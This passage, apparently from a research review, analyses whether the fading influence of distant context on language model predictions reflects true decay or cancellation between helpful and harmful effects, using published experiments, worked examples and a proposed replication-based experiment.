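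Even these two curves differ in more than sign. The loss depends only on the true next token, whereas the scores compare whole output distributions. Cífka and Liutkus also scaled the absolute scores for each prediction to add up to 1 and averaged their logarithms, which reduces the weight of rare large scores.

Their scores could give a net-to-gross ratio at every distance with no further runs of the model. Let *D*(*c*) be the KL divergence between the predictions from the full context and from the last *c* tokens. The token that extends the context from *c* − 1 to *c* tokens has the score *D*(*c* − 1) − *D*(*c*). The scores of all tokens beyond distance *c* sum to *D*(*c*), because the intermediate terms drop out and the divergence is zero at the full context. This sum is the net effect of those tokens, and the sum of their absolute scores is the gross effect.

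For example, suppose *D* is 0.30 nats at 100 tokens, and adding four more tokens one at a time changes it to 0.45, 0.10, 0.20 and 0. The tokens' scores are −0.15, +0.35, −0.10 and +0.20. Their net effect is 0.30 and their gross effect is 0.80, so the ratio of net to gross is 0.38. Cífka and Liutkus don't report this ratio. A low value would show that the prediction moves back and forth as the context grows, which needn't mean that any of the text is misleading.

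### Counting sentences that help and hurt

Barenholtz's sentence-removal experiment gives more direct evidence about signs. He used 20 English fiction documents and 20 English TED talks, with 1,024 tokens of context before each target. He removed one earlier sentence at a time and recorded whether the target's perplexity rose or fell; a rise meant the sentence had been helping. About 90% of sentences within 32 tokens of the target helped, compared with 55–60% of those more than 500 tokens away.

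If all effects were the same size and a share *p* were positive, the net-to-gross ratio would be |2*p* − 1|. The table gives this ratio, and its last column is based on another interpretation of the same shares, in which some sentences really help and the rest have no real effect, so noise makes half of the rest look helpful.

| Sentences | Share that help | Ratio if effects are equal in size | Share that really help if the rest are noise |
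|---|---|---|---|
| Within 32 tokens | about 90% | 0.8 | 80% |
| Beyond 500 tokens | 55–60% | 0.1–0.2 | 10–20% |
| Pure noise | 50% | about 0 | 0% |

In the first interpretation, cancellation removes 80–90% of the gross effect at long range but only 20% at short range, as the argument requires. In the second, no distant sentence has a real negative effect. Sign counts alone can't distinguish the two interpretations.

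The equal-size assumption is also doubtful. Barenholtz reports that the magnitudes were very unequal. The five strongest sentences in a context accounted for 30–51% of the total positive influence, though he attributes this to their closeness to the target. If 58% of distant sentences help, and the helpful ones have twice the average effect of the harmful ones, the ratio is 0.47 instead of 0.16. If instead the harmful ones have about 1.4 times the average effect of the helpful ones, the ratio falls to zero. Separate totals for the positive and negative effects at each distance would settle this, but the paper reports only how concentrated the magnitudes are.

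Sampling error is a smaller problem. If sentences average 25 tokens, the 40 documents contain about 840 sentences beyond 500 tokens. If those sentences were independent, the share would have a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so even 55% would be clearly above 50%. The true standard error is larger because sentences from the same document share a target.

In the counts from Hu and colleagues, increases and decreases in probability are also nearly balanced across target tokens. When the context of Yi-6B grew from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, 54.6% of the tokens whose probability changed became more likely. When it grew from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, 52.9% did. If all changes had the same size, the ratios of net change to total change would be 0.09 and 0.06.

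The average net gain at the first of these steps was 0.027 nats. If gains and losses were equal in average size, the gross effect would be 0.29 nats per token. If gains were on average twice as large as losses, it would be only 0.065 nats. Both figures fit the published counts, so the amount of cancellation is uncertain by more than a factor of four.

Sun and colleagues provide a clearer case of opposite effects on different targets. Shuffling distant text slightly lowered the Routing Transformer's average perplexity, but it made some tokens harder to predict, including those in words that the tokenizer splits into several pieces and those that the model could copy only from distant text. Since the average still fell, other tokens must have become easier to predict, and their improvement hid the benefit of word order for the first group.

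### Change of direction and shrinkage

Xiang's experiment with pairs of prompts shows how much of the apparent decay comes from cancellation between different continuations. He summarised the offset, meaning the difference between the model's internal vectors after the two prompts, in two ways:

*S* = squared length of the average offset

*M* = average squared length of the offsets

Suppose the offsets after two continuations are (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), so *S* is 9, while *M* is 10. Farther from the prompt, suppose they are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so *S* is 1 and *M* is 2. *S* has fallen by a factor of 9 and *M* by a factor of 5. The shorter offsets account for a factor of 5 in the fall in *S*, and their weaker agreement in direction accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8.

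The next table gives the decay exponents for the length of the offset, computed from each summary. The ranges cover several deep layers, and the gap is the difference between the midpoints of the ranges.

| Model | Exponent from *S* | Exponent from *M* | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters, trained | 0.58–0.67 | 0.52–0.57 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained | 0.55–0.62 | 0.52–0.58 | 0.035 |
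| Pythia, 160 million parameters, untrained | 0.36–0.41 | the same | at most 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, untrained | 0.18–0.26 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.065 |

In trained Pythia, the typical offset becomes about 12 times shorter when distance increases a hundredfold (an exponent of 0.545). The average offset becomes about 18 times shorter, so changes in direction add a factor of only 1.4. Shrinkage therefore accounts for about 87% of the average offset's decay exponent in trained Pythia and 94% in trained Qwen. In untrained Qwen, where the average offset decays much more slowly, shrinkage accounts for about 70%.

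*M* and *S* fall at similar rates. If cancellation were the main reason that a prompt's influence appears to fade, *M* would stay nearly level while *S* fell. This comparison is the best evidence against a large role for cancellation, because both summaries come from the same runs of the same model. In Liu and Liu's experiment with company filings, the average absolute and signed effects on the 9-billion-parameter base model also shrank in long contexts.

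But Xiang's comparison covers only one stage at which effects can cancel. He squares the offsets before averaging over pairs of prompts, so opposite effects of different prompts don't cancel in either summary. Even an offset that keeps the same direction can raise the probability of the true next word in one place and lower it in another, depending on what that word is. So the result doesn't show how much these effects cancel in an average of log-probability changes.

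Maiorca and colleagues checked for another kind of cancellation, between the attention heads that pass on an earlier token's influence. If the heads' contributions pointed in unrelated directions, the squared length of their sum would equal the sum of their squared lengths. The actual length stayed within 5% of that benchmark throughout the training of a Pythia model, and was at most 17% below it in four finished models. The heads therefore oppose each other only slightly more than unrelated vectors would. The benchmark includes a lot of cancellation, since ten contributions of length 1 at right angles to each other have a combined length of about 3.2, compared with 10 if they all pointed the same way. Opposition would have to grow with distance to affect a decay exponent, and these overall figures don't show that it does.

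### Other explanations for the gap

#### The quadratic law

When a model is calibrated and the shifts in probability are small, the signed exponent can be up to twice the unsigned one. Most published pairs have a signed-to-unsigned ratio between 1 and 2, so this relationship could explain most of the gap even if no text misleads the model.

The cancelled effects would then be real use of context. In the earlier example, distant text raises the probability of one word from 0.50 to 0.52, and that word comes next 52% of the time. The other 48% of cases count as losses, but the text hasn't misled the model, because it correctly lowered the probability of the less likely outcome. The signed average is 50 times smaller than the average absolute change in log-probability, but it doesn't understate the benefit.

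A researcher can calculate how much cancellation the law predicts from the model's outputs alone. For a calibrated model, the average gain should equal KL(*p* ‖ *q*), where *p* is the distribution with the distant text and *q* the distribution without it. The matching prediction for the unsigned measure is

average absolute change = Σ *p*(*w*) · |log [*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*)]|

The actual averages are then calculated from the true next tokens. If the actual gain matches the predicted gain, calibration accounts for the losses. If the actual gain is lower, either the model relies too much on the distant text or the text is misleading.

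#### Noise and damage from the edit

A noise floor makes unsigned influence appear to last longer than it does, and it pushes the share of helpful sentences towards 50%. Both patterns appear in the published results. Logarithmic scores can also make a tiny disturbance to a very unlikely token look like a large effect, as Vakilian and colleagues point out. A rise from 0.000001 to 0.000003 counts as 1.10 nats, the same as a rise from 0.20 to 0.60. They therefore used the change in probability to select the tokens that depend on long context.

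Removing a sentence also shortens the context, which can change the prediction regardless of what the sentence said. In Barenholtz's control experiment, perplexity fell with longer contexts even when the tokens were random. Deleting an irrelevant sentence might therefore raise perplexity very slightly, and the sentence would be counted as helpful. If so, somewhat more than 50% of distant sentences would be counted as helpful even if their content had no effect, and even less of the observed 55–60% would reflect their content.

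The sign can also depend on the scale used to measure the effect. When Dangal and Shakya replaced prepositions in a LLaMA model's context, the target's average probability fell by 0.017 at a distance of 10 tokens and by only 0.006 at 100, so the replacement looks slightly harmful. But it looks helpful when measured by the target's average rank among the model's possible words, which improved by 19 places at 30 tokens and by 372 at 105. An average rank depends heavily on words far down the list, where a small change in probability can move a word past hundreds of others.

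#### Redundancy

Sun and colleagues found that deleting distant copies of a target word made the word harder to predict, but had no effect if the word also occurred within the nearest 2,000 tokens. A distant copy that is redundant in this way gets a score close to zero whether or not the researcher takes absolute values.

Redundancy therefore can't explain why unsigned influence extends farther back than signed influence. But it can make distant text look unimportant in both kinds of profile, so models could be using distant text more than the averages suggest even if cancellation were negligible.

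#### Text that misleads

Some context makes predictions worse. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) placed irrelevant text before factual questions and found that the text lowered the logit of the correct answer, whether it was about physics, the geography of another country, or a different fact about the same country. The short versions of this text had only 8–18 words. The main experiment used the most damaging sentence for each question, but randomly chosen sentences produced a weaker version of the same pattern. The experiment shows that irrelevant text can have a consistent negative effect, but it doesn't show how far that effect reaches, because the sentences were close to the question.

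*What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) found that deleting selected context words could improve a model's accuracy. When the experimenters filled the gaps with nouns and verbs from farther back, usable information rose by 0.2% in the mid-range condition and fell by 0.6% in the long-range condition. The paper's tentative explanation is that the models had overfit, learning chance patterns in their training texts.

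If misleading text causes many of the negative scores at long range, cancellation does hide real influence. But that influence is a defect, so the signed average should subtract it.

### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would compute the signed and unsigned measures from the same scores, so that they differ only in whether the researcher takes absolute values. Comparing two attribution methods would not be enough. For example, DeltaTrace, from Liang and colleagues, gives signed scores in nats, and the Semantic Scope gives the length of a gradient, so they differ in much more than the sign. The name "gradient times input" can also refer to either a signed or an unsigned score. In their tests of Jacobian Scopes, Liu and colleagues define it as the length of the vector of products, which is unsigned, whereas other studies add the products and keep the sign.

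The experiment could work as follows:

1. Take one target from each of 800 documents and choose a sentence at each of several distances, such as 50, 500 and 5,000 tokens back.
2. Write two paraphrases of each sentence, A and B, and four neutral sentences of the same length in tokens. Replacing a sentence with one of equal length leaves every other token in its position.
3. Measure the effect of A as the target's log-probability with A minus its log-probability with the first neutral sentence. Measure the effect of B against the second neutral sentence.
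4. As a placebo, compare the first neutral sentence with the second, and the third with the fourth.
5. Repeat the measurements with nearby mentions of the same fact removed, to detect redundancy.

The average effect of B is the signed measure, and the average of its absolute values is the unsigned one. A third measure uses A to determine the sign and B to determine the size:

replicated effect = sign(effect of A) · (effect of B)

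If the effects are pure noise, the sign for A is unrelated to the effect of B, and the replicated effect averages zero. Real effects contribute positively whether they help or hurt. Suppose the true effect is 0.01 nats in either direction, and each measurement has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A then has the correct sign 84% of the time, and the replicated effect averages 0.0068 nats, which underestimates the true size. The two paraphrases need different neutral sentences, because an oddity in a shared one would affect both measurements and look like a real effect.

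The number of documents is based on the sentence counts. With 800 independent targets, the difference between the shares of positive effects for real edits and for placebos has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. If the true shares were 55% for real edits and 50% for placebos, they would differ by two standard errors. Barenholtz had 20 documents in each corpus, which is too few to detect this difference reliably with one target per document.

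The researcher should also predict the signs before running the experiment. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that a context raises the average log-probability of every word that appears in it. If so, distant sentences that contain the target word should raise its probability, and those that contain its strongest rival should usually lower it, because raising one word's probability reduces the total left for the others. In the novel, an early mention of someone's coat should make "veil" slightly less likely.

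A distant sentence could matter without repeating words, so other test sentences should bear on the target without naming it, as "Ilse keeps the village's bees" does for "veil". Neither paraphrase should contain the target or its main rival. Barenholtz's results suggest another prediction, because in fiction the first one or two sentences of the context helped slightly more than their distance alone would imply, possibly because they introduce characters who return later. The difference was only about a tenth of the average effect of a sentence, so testing this prediction would require more data.

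The table shows the long-range result that each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Replicated effect | Predicted signs | Actual gain compared with the calibrated prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing effects in a calibrated model | Well above the signed average | Mostly correct, for helpful and harmful sentences | About equal |
| Misleading text | Above zero | Mostly correct, especially for harmful sentences | Lower |
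| Noise or damage from the edit | About zero | No better than chance | Not informative |
| Redundancy | Small until nearby mentions are removed | Correct only once they are removed | About equal |

These explanations can all be partly true, and how much each contributes may change with distance. Cancellation can explain the published gap only if the replicated effect declines more slowly than the signed average, at close to the rate of the unsigned average. If the replicated effect falls as fast as the signed average while the unsigned average levels off near the placebo, then the unsigned average at long distances is mostly noise.
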